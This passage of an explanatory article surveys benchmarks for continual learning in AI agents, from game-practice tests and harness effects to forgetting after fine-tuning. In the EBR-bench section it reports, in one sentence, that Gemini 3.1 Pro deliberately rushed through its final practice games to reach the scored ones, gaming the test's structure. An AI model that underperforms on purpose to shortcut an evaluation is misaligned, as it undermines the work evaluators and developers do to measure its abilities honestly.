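| Sales forecasts | 71 | 65 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
| Average | 25.4 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 8.6 |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the leader's average, which would fall to about 16% without that task. The company in the task deletes its old sales records each year, but the agent's own files survive, so an agent can greatly improve its forecasts just by saving the data. This is a useful kind of learning, but it requires much less insight than working out an opponent's strategy.

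Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. I̶n̶ fact, their results support a weaker claim.

With GPT-5.4, the study's most widely tested model, Mem0 matched plain in-context learning, while the notepad gained only 7.8%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than plain in-context learning, at 9.4% against 6.2%. No memory system was reliably better than keeping everything in context, and some were much worse.

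By late November 2026, the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain with Snorkel AI still listed the same 12 systems, but with revised figures. Claude Code now tied with plain in-context learning on Sonnet 4.6 at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 scored 22.4%, plain in-context learning 18.9%, and ACE 7.7%. Other leaderboards on the same site include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but this one doesn't, so it can't show whether current models learn better.

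The length of the sequences may also favour plain in-context learning. Asawa describes them as medium-length and warns that they may not have exposed the limits of in-context learning. The quality of a system's memory should matter more once its history no longer fits in the model's input.

### Stale beliefs and overreactions

Asawa and colleagues split each normalised gain into two parts that add up to the total. They divide a task into stages, such as the database questions before and after the migration. The stability part comes from the first problem in each stage, where the agent has only older experience to use. The plasticity part comes from all the other problems, where it has already had some feedback from the current stage:

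stability part = share of problems that open a stage × their average gain / headroom

plasticity part = share of all other problems × their average gain / headroom

Stability here means that old experience helps in a new stage. This is closer to forward transfer than to the usual meaning of stability, which is keeping old abilities. Most of the tasks never return to an earlier stage, although the poker task brings back two of its opponents.

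The stability part is also small by construction. In the database task, only questions 1 and 21 count towards it, and the agent has no experience at question 1. Even a perfect score on question 21 would add only about 2.5 percentage points. Comparing the stability of two systems is therefore more informative than comparing one system's stability with its plasticity.

The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 gained the most from stability but adapted less well to new information. Plain in-context learning and Claude Code adapted quickly within a stage. ACE and plain in-context learning with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated problems of the same kind.

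Records of individual runs help explain these results. In the database task, agents often kept an early wrong belief even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the sales task, one agent made the opposite mistake, treating its latest score as a correction and giving too little weight to everything it had seen before. After a score of 0.945, it decided that its forecasts for a bed frame in New York were too high and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided that the forecasts had been too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Each score covered 75 forecasts, so a change of 0.009 was very weak evidence about one bed frame.

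Another agent had useful notes but didn't apply them. In the fifteenth survival dataset, it had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, and the data lacked the traits that defined 28 of them. Although the agent had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies, it decided that these groups belonged to a different study and gave all 28 the same estimates. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity, but the agent failed to reuse old information, so the error fits their definition of a stability failure at least as well.

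Experience can also make an agent much worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) in its stateless run but only 115 with the notepad. An evaluator who saw only the second result would know that the agent made a profit but not that its notes had made it play worse.

### The Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests longer professional jobs. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in the same role. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent lists the bug fixes the team has missed, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old core, prepares a security review and writes notices for customers. The later assignments reuse results from the earlier ones.

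Each level has an average of 27 criteria, and a submission must meet all of them to pass. If the agent fails a level, the ladder ends and the remaining levels count as failures. The harness can keep memories and skills from one ladder to the next. Each system took the whole exam twice. In Trial 1, the agent could submit once per level. In Trial 2, after a failed submission, the agent received feedback on the type of criterion it had missed and could revise and resubmit.

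Of the 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of the 600 levels in Trial 1 and 47.7% in Trial 2. Even in Trial 2 it finished only 28 of the 120 ladders. The median system improved by 5.3 percentage points between trials. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 13.2 points, and one system got slightly worse.

The harness made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Trial 2 with the open agent harness Hermes-Agent, compared with 16.8% with OpenClaw. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7%, three points less than Gemini 3.7 Flash in the same harness.

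None of these numbers separates learning from skill. Hermes-Agent may keep better memories than OpenClaw, or it may handle files and tools better. Zhao and colleagues say that a matched run that resets the harness before each ladder would measure the value of knowledge kept between tasks, but they don't report one.

That control would still not measure learning within a ladder. One ladder may involve chip design and the next accounting, so the most useful thing to carry over between them might be familiarity with the exam's 19 simulated applications. To measure learning from level 1 to level 5, an evaluator would need to reset the agent before each level but keep the files from earlier levels. The exam's software could support this because it can start an agent at any level with the necessary files.

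The pass rates at successive levels can't replace this control. Among ladders still running in Trial 2, the median pass rate rose from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. This rise may partly reflect selection rather than learning, because an agent reaches level 5 only on ladders that suit it. Later levels also have more criteria, which tends to lower the pass rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that selection and experience both affect these rates.

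The improvement between trials measures something narrower than continual learning, because an agent can correct one report without doing better on the next. Suppose an agent submits a report without its sources, then adds them after feedback about missing evidence. It has learned something for later work only if its next report includes the sources from the start. The exam's main results combine first and second submissions, so they don't show how often this happens. The exam also had no run in which agents resubmitted without feedback, so part of the improvement may come from the extra attempt alone.

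The ladder format also magnifies small improvements. An agent that never learns and passes half of the levels it attempts would pass 19% of all levels. If a second submission raised its pass rate on each level to 55%, it would pass 23% of all levels. The share of ladders completed through level 2 would rise by 21%, and the share completed through level 5 would rise by 61%. The exam's median relative improvements were 22.5% at level 2 and 75% at level 5. The format could therefore account for most of the larger improvement at level 5, even without any transfer between levels.

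The grading is another source of uncertainty. An AI grader agreed with human judges on 96.9% of individual criteria, but one wrong judgement is enough to fail a correct submission. If the errors were independent, a submission with 27 criteria would have only a 42% chance of being graded correctly on all of them. Errors probably cluster, so the real figure should be higher. Agreement on whole levels would still be more informative than agreement on individual criteria.

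### Changing only the earlier experience

A more direct way to test transfer is to keep the later task the same and change what the agent did before it. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) does this by controlling how tasks are related. In its compositional sequences, the solution to an early task, or the evidence or method behind it, is deliberately useful later, while its naive sequences don't guarantee such a connection. Across coding, research and language tasks, results for different memory designs differed little on the naive sequences, but the compositional ones showed clearer differences in how well the designs took in new experience. On naive sequences and separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes reduced performance. A test therefore needs both kinds of sequence, because an agent in real use won't know in advance which of its memories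 are relevant.

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether solved puzzles help an agent with new ones. The agent can ask up to 20 questions to discover the hidden explanation of a strange story. It attempts the same story either with no earlier experience or after six other stories, whose solutions it can still read. Experience raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's score from 24.5 to 37.1 out of 100, but it was the only one of five models that clearly benefited, and the test uses only seven stories. The agents scored far higher when they also had hints about the current story, but they lost most of that improvement when the hints stopped. Hints, like the second submission in the Continual Learning Exam, help with the current task but may not help with the next one.

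AhaBench also tests what an example has to contain for an agent to learn from it. After the agent attempts a computational problem, it sees either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. It then tries the same kind of problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after seeing the explanation and code, but only 6% after seeing the answer alone. However, adapting working code is much easier than discovering a method. Cheng and colleagues did not test the explanation and the code separately, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

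Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, apply the stateless comparison to machine learning research. An agent has 30 minutes to build a model for a problem such as forecasting electricity use, and then moves on to a related problem. In the run with experience, it keeps its conversation and files. The main measure is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. Experience improved this measure for all five agents, by 3.0 to 21.3 points out of 100. It raised the score of the final solution by 7.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but changed it by less than one point in either direction for the other four agents.

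Much of the benefit came from a faster start. The average advantage of the experienced agents was 24 points after a quarter of the time but only 1.2 points at the deadline. Kimi K3, which had the largest gain, produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. The score counts as zero until then, so those minutes are worth about 20 points. When Qin and colleagues started timing at the first working solution and subtracted its score, the advantage disappeared for every agent, so there is no sign that experience made the agents better at improving a solution once they had one.

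Most of these comparisons use a single pair of runs. In three repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain in average score varied by up to 7.1 points, more than that model's overall gain of 6.1. The larger gains of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are more convincing.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of an agent's memory matters. They reset the agent before each task and gave it written lessons from related tasks, lessons from unrelated tasks, or none. With relevant lessons, three of the four agents produced better first solutions than with unrelated ones, but were slower to find good solutions overall. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two kinds of lesson improved the final result by similar amounts. Comparing relevant lessons only with an empty memory would have made this improvement look like an effect of their content, when irrelevant text could also produce it.

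### Why the tests give different answers

The disagreement comes partly from differences in scoring. Continual Learning Bench gives more points for using fewer queries or steps in its database and code tasks, so an agent can show a gain even if it would have found the answer anyway. Continual AutoResearch measures speed and final quality separately, and finds a consistent effect only on speed. Speed and quality both matter to a company that pays for an agent by the hour, but a single score that combines them can make a faster agent look more capable.

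A test with a generous time limit will tend to show less learning than a test with a tight one. When Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes on one group of tasks, experience improved the final result less as the limit grew. With more time, the agent without memory could rediscover what the agent with memory remembered.

The type of knowledge that agents can gain during a test affects whether the test stays useful as models improve. General research skill helps an agent start quickly, but stronger models already have more of it. In Continual AutoResearch, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.9 without experience, and experience did not improve its final results, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.3 and gained 7.6 points. In the radio task of Continual Learning Bench, every model had the same low stateless score, because general ability does not reveal a silent transmitter. Future models will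 have just as much to learn when the facts exist only in the test environment.

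## Testing whether practice improves play in unfamiliar games

A model is unlikely to have learned much about an obscure game in training, which is the same advantage the silent transmitters have in the radio task. An agent can also play the game many times under the same rules, so it has a fair chance to improve with practice.

The research group Epoch AI built its benchmark, EBR-bench, on Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the group wanted a game that models play badly at first but that nothing obviously stops them from learning. Earthborne Rangers consists almost entirely of cards and needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision can't explain a low score. It rewards both long-term strategy and careful play from turn to turn. The test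 covers only the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours. Mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

Results from a famous game are harder to interpret. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the video game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. Models have already learned a lot about that game, which is nearly ten years old, so Epoch also tested Astra on the 2026 sequel. At each game's hardest setting, Astra won 35% of runs in the sequel and 17% in the original. However, the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the comparison doesn't show how much prior knowledge helped.

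### No improvement in July 2026

In the first version of EBR-bench, each agent played the game 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of its playthroughs counted. It had the rulebook, a card database, a map, and instructions encouraging it to take notes and learn from mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. All three completed far fewer objectives than one experienced human player, who had completed 20 of the 21.

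Epoch AI guessed that new human players would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on their first attempt at the game, mostly towards the lower end, and expected the models to beat many of these players. Scores had risen modestly over the previous year, but only because newer models started with higher scores.

The agents' main tactical weakness was a part of the game called fatigue. A player starts each day with a deck of 24 cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Creatures and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, so a player who ignores them has less time to complete objectives. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula, in which the deck loses one card per round in normal play plus the cards lost to fatigue:

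rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds. Managing fatigue as well as an expert would have almost doubled their playing time, but neither model learned to do so in 30 playthroughs.

The models also explored very little. Players choose one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which makes 32 basic types of deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Someone with 24 practice games would presumably try many types, but each model used a single type in 50% to 100% of its practice games. Newer models explored no more than older ones, and Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wasted practice games 21 to 24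 by ending each one as quickly as possible to reach the games that counted.

Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. This tested whether they could use good notes written for them. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, which suggests that note-taking was only part of the problem. But a more specific guide that Epoch wrote later, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, had a larger effect, so the first guide was partly responsible for the small gain.

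Epoch AI concluded that AI systems remain fairly limited by what their training covered. One game is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially as the first version used only one to three runs per model. *EdgeBench* (2026), released the same month, reached a much more optimistic conclusion from 134 tasks in science, software, games and other fields. It found that agents' scores rose with hours of interaction, and that their learning speed roughly doubled every three months across generations of models.

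The two results don't necessarily conflict. An EdgeBench agent works on one task for at least 12 hours with detailed feedback, so it can improve by trying many solutions and keeping the best. The Earthborne Rangers agent has to discover which events count as objectives and then play a new game well from the beginning.

### Comparing ten playthroughs with two

A flat learning curve doesn't prove that practice was useless, because an agent may score badly in practice games while it tries things out. In late July Epoch therefore added a control, which Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes along with the benchmark's later changes. In the standard run, the agent plays eight practice games and two scored ones. In the control run it plays only two games, and its instructions are to score as high as possible from the start. Epoch takes the better of the two scored games in each run:

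learning score = best scored game after practice − best game in the two-game run

The learning score is close to the gain over a stateless run, except that the control agent can take notes in its first game and use them in its second. The score therefore measures the value of eight extra games rather than the value of all the agent's experience. An agent that completes 4 objectives in its first game and 9 in every later game has clearly learned something, but its learning score is zero because both runs have a best score of 9.

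Taking the better of two games also favours erratic play. An agent that scores 4 and 12 beats one that scores 10 twice. Since Epoch applies the same rule to both runs, much of this effect should cancel out, unless practice makes the agent's play more or less consistent.

### People as a comparison

From 15 July to 15 August 2026, Epoch AI ran the same test on people. It recruited 15 participants from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Their experience with games in general and with Earthborne Rangers varied. Two dropped out early, and Epoch kept the results of the other 13. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for completing at least 10 objectives or 50% for at least 15. They played through a text interface on the same game engine as the agents. Each had ten playthroughs, but could stop sooner by declaring in advance that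 the next two would be the scored ones. The highest human score so far is 21, the maximum.

Epoch calculated human learning scores differently because people can't forget their practice before a separate two-game run. It subtracted each person's best score in the first two games from their best score in the final two.

People may look like better learners than they are, because they knew that their early games didn't count. Suppose someone spends two games exploring, with a best score of 5, and eventually reaches 13. Their learning score is 8, but it would have been 6 if they had played those two games for points and scored 7. Epoch AI replies that the game is hard enough for early scores to be low anyway, and that the records of play show participants making an earnest effort from the start. Both points are reasonable, but a separate group who played only two games, both for points, would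 have settled whether exploring lowered the early scores.

The sample is also small and far from random. If the two people who left did so because they weren't making progress, excluding them also raised the average.

### Gains from practice by late 2026

In the summer, the first models tested with the new comparison had learning scores that were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Epoch AI reported that, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other frontier models completed two to three more.

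Five objectives is almost a quarter of the maximum score, so this is a large change from July. The smaller gains are less certain. In September Epoch cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five to make room for more kinds of experiment. If individual runs' scores have a standard deviation of three objectives, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.9. A gain of two or three could then easily be chance, but a gain of five probably isn't, although the best result from several models and settings tends to include some luck.

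The test's instructions also changed between July and October, stating more clearly after 21 August that agents were responsible for discovering the 21 objectives. That could encourage an agent to explore, which would help it more over ten games than over two. But Epoch observed that more capable models wrote better notes, so some of the improvement is probably real. The best check would be to rerun July's models with the October instructions, in both the ten-game and two-game versions.

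According to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* of 7 October, by Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. Earlier models had used the card too, but none had worked out its full potential. Epoch banned the card in September and found that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models. Even without the card, models from Astra onwards have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human.

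Epoch bans the card in the main test because if an agent always scores 21, the benchmark can't detect anything else it learns. A perfect score also doesn't show that Astra discovered the trick through practice, because it might have found it just as easily in the two-game run. But finding a winning trick is something practice should teach, and the best human player had found the same card. Epoch therefore still runs new models with the card as a side experiment.

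By early December there was stronger evidence of learning. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That claim is hard to reconcile with the five objectives that Opus 5.5 gained in October, though the Opus result may have depended on its particular setting. Still, the finding reverses the headline of July's report within about five months, on a game that Epoch chose because models were unlikely to know it.

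### What the outside audit criticised

Epoch hired Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to review the first version of EBR-bench. The auditors praised it as a game benchmark and found no particular flaws in its tasks, but they were more critical of it as a test of continual learning. An agent with frozen weights could retain lessons only through its notes and the summaries made by compaction, and the auditors thought the set-up made poor use of both. They also found that agents left contradictions in their notes, which they often filled with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies.

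| The auditors' suggestion | Epoch's response |
|---|---|
| Turn off notes or compaction to see what each contributes | Added the two-game run as an approximation |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because organising notes is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because they added cost but little improvement |
| Warn agents before compaction and align it with breaks in the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the ability |
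| Use one compaction method for every model | Declined, because users will probably have each company's own method |

The two-game run shows whether extra practice helped, but not whether models retained the lessons through their notes or their summaries. Epoch AI considered turning both off impractical because models compact their history several times in a single playthrough. Turning off only the notes would still have been informative.

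Most of the other disagreements come from different aims. The auditors wanted to know how much a model could learn under good conditions, while Epoch wanted to know how much it learns with the minimal support it might have in ordinary use. Epoch accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most a model can learn. July's result therefore shows that three models failed to learn the game with a particular harness, but it is much weaker evidence that they couldn't learn it.

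Epoch's own experiments show that the set-up matters. It tested five models with compaction at two points, once when the history reached 250,000 tokens and once at about 90% of the model's input limit, which meant 880,000 to 950,000 tokens for most of them.

| Model | Effect of earlier compaction on the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 |
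| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 |

GPT-5.5 gained 2.8 objectives when the harness summarised its history sooner, about as much as most frontier models gained from practice in October. This may be because models usually perform worse on very long inputs. Fable 5 did much better with the longer history, so no single setting is fair to every model.

For a few weeks Epoch ran each new model with both settings and published the better score, which tends to favour lucky results. It now uses 250,000 tokens for every model except the Claude Fable series. These figures are for total scores. The learning score would not change if a setting helped equally in the ten-game and two-game runs, but equal help seems unlikely because an agent that plays ten games goes through about five times as many compactions.

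Epoch AI has also added a version in which one agent can direct up to four others and up to four games can run at once. Epoch had noticed that single agents kept trying the same strategies, and wanted to see whether several agents would explore more widely. The scored games stay locked until all the practice games are over, so the agents can use everything they learned in practice when they play for a score.

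### Counting the actions needed to learn a new game

EBR-bench tests whether an agent plays better after many hours of practice. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, tests how quickly an agent can learn a small game it has never seen. The games are abstract and turn-based and come without instructions, so the agent has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is, then reach that goal through a series of levels. ARC Prize tested the games on people to set their difficulty, and people can solve all of them.

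The benchmark measures action efficiency, the number of actions an agent needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If that median is 40 and an agent needs 30, the agent has used 25% fewer actions. The baseline is harder to beat because it excludes people who failed the level.

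Action efficiency resembles the measure of how much experience an agent needs to reach a threshold. It rewards an agent for learning from little evidence, whereas a completion score would also reward one that tried everything. But it doesn't separate exploration from execution. An agent that plans a shorter route through a maze uses fewer actions in total than a person, even if it needed just as many to learn the rules. Action efficiency also doesn't count the time an agent spends thinking between actions.

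Astra, at maximum reasoning effort and in its best-performing harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once the leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games.

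This is strong evidence that Astra can learn quickly within one game, but it doesn't show improvement from one game to the next. The test doesn't require the agent to carry lessons between games or to replay an old game after learning new ones. The games also have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which isn't true of much real work. ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

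### Where Astra kept what it learned

Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's own reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort. Depending on the level, the test cost about $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness and $17,000 to $23,000 with the Provider Adapter. The scores were:

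| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each harness setup, regardless of effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to over 80 at the low setting. Both setups used the same weights and games, so the difference comes from what the harness kept. Much of what Astra learned during a game was in its reasoning, and its notes didn't fully replace that reasoning.

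In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In one, it wrote "14+=(59,11)" to record the coordinates of the control that lengthened a particular mechanism. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and denser than those of other models, yet Astra still scored far lower when it had to rely on them. A developer who tests a model only with written notes could therefore seriously underestimate how well it learns.

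Memory may not explain the whole gap. With the Standard harness, Astra had to reconstruct its understanding from its notes, which took extra work and gave it more chances to make mistakes. On the combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Reasoning effort also made little difference with the Provider Adapter but a large difference with the Standard harness, perhaps because much of the extra thinking went into recovering what Astra had already worked out. ARC Prize tested preserved reasoning and compaction together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

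OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. When Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) examined changes to that announcement, OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run. But on ARC-AGI-3, the harness alone changed the score by at least 35 points. ARC Prize now publishes and labels the results from both harnesses, because the Standard harness compares companies' models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its own company's tools.

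Astra could also store what it learned as software in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. It wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize cautions that its human participants had no such tools, so these runs measure the model and its software together. For a company that wants to keep what its agents learn, programs like these have the same advantages over hidden reasoning that plain notes do.

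## Testing what a model learns into its weights

The agents that played these games had frozen weights, so a bad lesson could mislead them only while it stayed in their input. Training a lesson into the weights can also damage unrelated abilities. A test of a weight update therefore needs separate scores for what the model learned and what it kept.

### New ability plotted against old

The evaluator starts by finding something the model can't do yet. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. Before the update, the model answered none of the questions about them correctly, so any correct answers afterwards must have come from the update. Finding a skill that a model lacks completely is harder. For example, the paper's model already scored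 32.1% on a set of chemistry questions.

The evaluator also chooses in advance which old abilities to test. Shenfeld and colleagues used six public benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and writing code, but none tests refusals or other safe behaviour. The set should include abilities fairly close to the new one. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each old task was to the training material and found the largest losses on moderately similar tasks. They attribute this to such tasks being close enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit.

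After the update, the evaluator tests both abilities and plots the scores as one point on a graph, with the new ability on one axis and the old ability on the other. Repeating this with different training settings produces a curve. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 1,000 trivia facts at several learning rates, then tested it on those facts and on unrelated factual questions, scoring each test from 0 to 1.

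| Learning rate | New facts | Old questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An evaluator who looked only at forgetting would choose the first setting, which seems to have taught the model nothing. Methods must therefore be compared at equal success on the new task. The chemistry results of Shenfeld and colleagues, in per cent, show the difference this makes:

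| Method | Chemistry | Average of six old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then a repair stage | 66.0 | 60.2 |
| Reweighted fine-tuning | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 |

The repair stage trains the model to answer general prompts as it did originally, while reweighting changes how much each training example counts so that the examples act more like the model's own output. The two methods have the same old score, but the reweighted model learned much less chemistry. Comparing the repair stage with ordinary fine-tuning is fairer because their chemistry scores are almost equal. The repair preserved about seven points of the old score. When no two results match this closely, the evaluator can run each method with many settings and compare their best old scores at the same new score.

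The average can hide a severe loss in one skill. After ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3, which accounts for more than half of the total decline. Its score on one test of common sense rose slightly.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and sparse memory

Ordinary fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers and can change every weight. The usual cheaper alternative is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

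W′ = W + BA

For a matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 numbers, a rank-32 adapter needs about 330,000 new numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but the model loses what it learned. While attached, the adapter also affects answers to unrelated questions, because the model uses the same matrices to compute them.

Lin and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA with a third method, sparse memory fine-tuning. They gave a 1.3-billion-weight model one trivia fact at a time and immediately updated its weights on paraphrases of that fact. Scores on the old questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts with that method.

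The method relies on a memory layer, which replaces one of the network's ordinary layers with a pool of a million slots. Each word fragment that the model reads activates only a few of them. This alone doesn't prevent forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general work, and changing them affects everything. The method therefore looks for slots that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. It borrows a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

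score of slot i = share of current activations that go to slot i × log((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that activated the slot. A slot that every batch activated scores zero, because log(1) = 0. The method then updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. Many facts require updates to far fewer slots. For example, the model learned the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* from updates to only 25.

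The 89% and 71% figures are losses from what appears to be a low starting score, only about 0.14 on the old questions for the ordinary model before training. Each method also used the optimiser (the rule for turning errors into weight changes) that suited it best. Lin and colleagues found that sparse memory still forgot less when every method used the same optimiser, so the choice of optimiser explains only part of the difference.

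The memory layer in this experiment was part of the model from the start of pretraining, which makes the method hard to apply to existing models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds memory layers after pretraining. It also found that the model learned quickly with minimal forgetting, while with ordinary fine-tuning it learned little and became much worse at school maths problems.

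### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning on maths, chemistry and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of a model with three billion weights, using the same prompts for both methods and rewarding only correct answers. With reinforcement learning, performance on old benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved, whereas even a small gain in maths from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss elsewhere.

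They explain this by how far the training shifts the model's answers on the new task. To measure the shift, they use KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers:

KL(old ‖ new) = sum over answers y of old(y) × log(old(y) / new(y))

The distance is zero when the two models agree exactly. It predicts forgetting using only prompts from the new task, so a developer can monitor it during training without the old data.

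Their toy experiment shows why equally accurate models can differ in this distance. A network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, it might first answer "4" with probability 0.60, "8" with 0.30 and "9" with 0.10. Reinforcement learning might change these to 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, which keeps the balance between the two right answers. Supervised training on examples that always use "8" for a 4 might change them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both networks would then be right 99% of the time on this picture, but the KL divergence is 0.14 after reinforcement learning and 2.33 after supervised training.

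In this toy experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. For stronger evidence than these correlations, the researchers calculated which correct labels would produce the least KL divergence in the toy network and used them for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement learning result. Forgetting seems to depend on which answers the model learns to give, rather than on the algorithm that teaches them.

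Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting because it penalizes wrong answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this on the chemistry task with four training methods that separately varied whether the model learned from its own answers and whether it learned from wrong ones. Training on the model's own answers, known as on-policy training, reduced forgetting with or without penalties, while penalties without on-policy training did little to reduce it.

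The theory still has gaps. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning finds the correct solution closest to the original model, but their proof measures closeness by KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicts forgetting. This mismatch is minor, since both directions predicted forgetting well in the toy experiment. The researchers also don't know why shifting a model's answers on one task makes it worse at others, or whether KL divergence also predicts forgetting in frontier models.

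### A model as its own teacher

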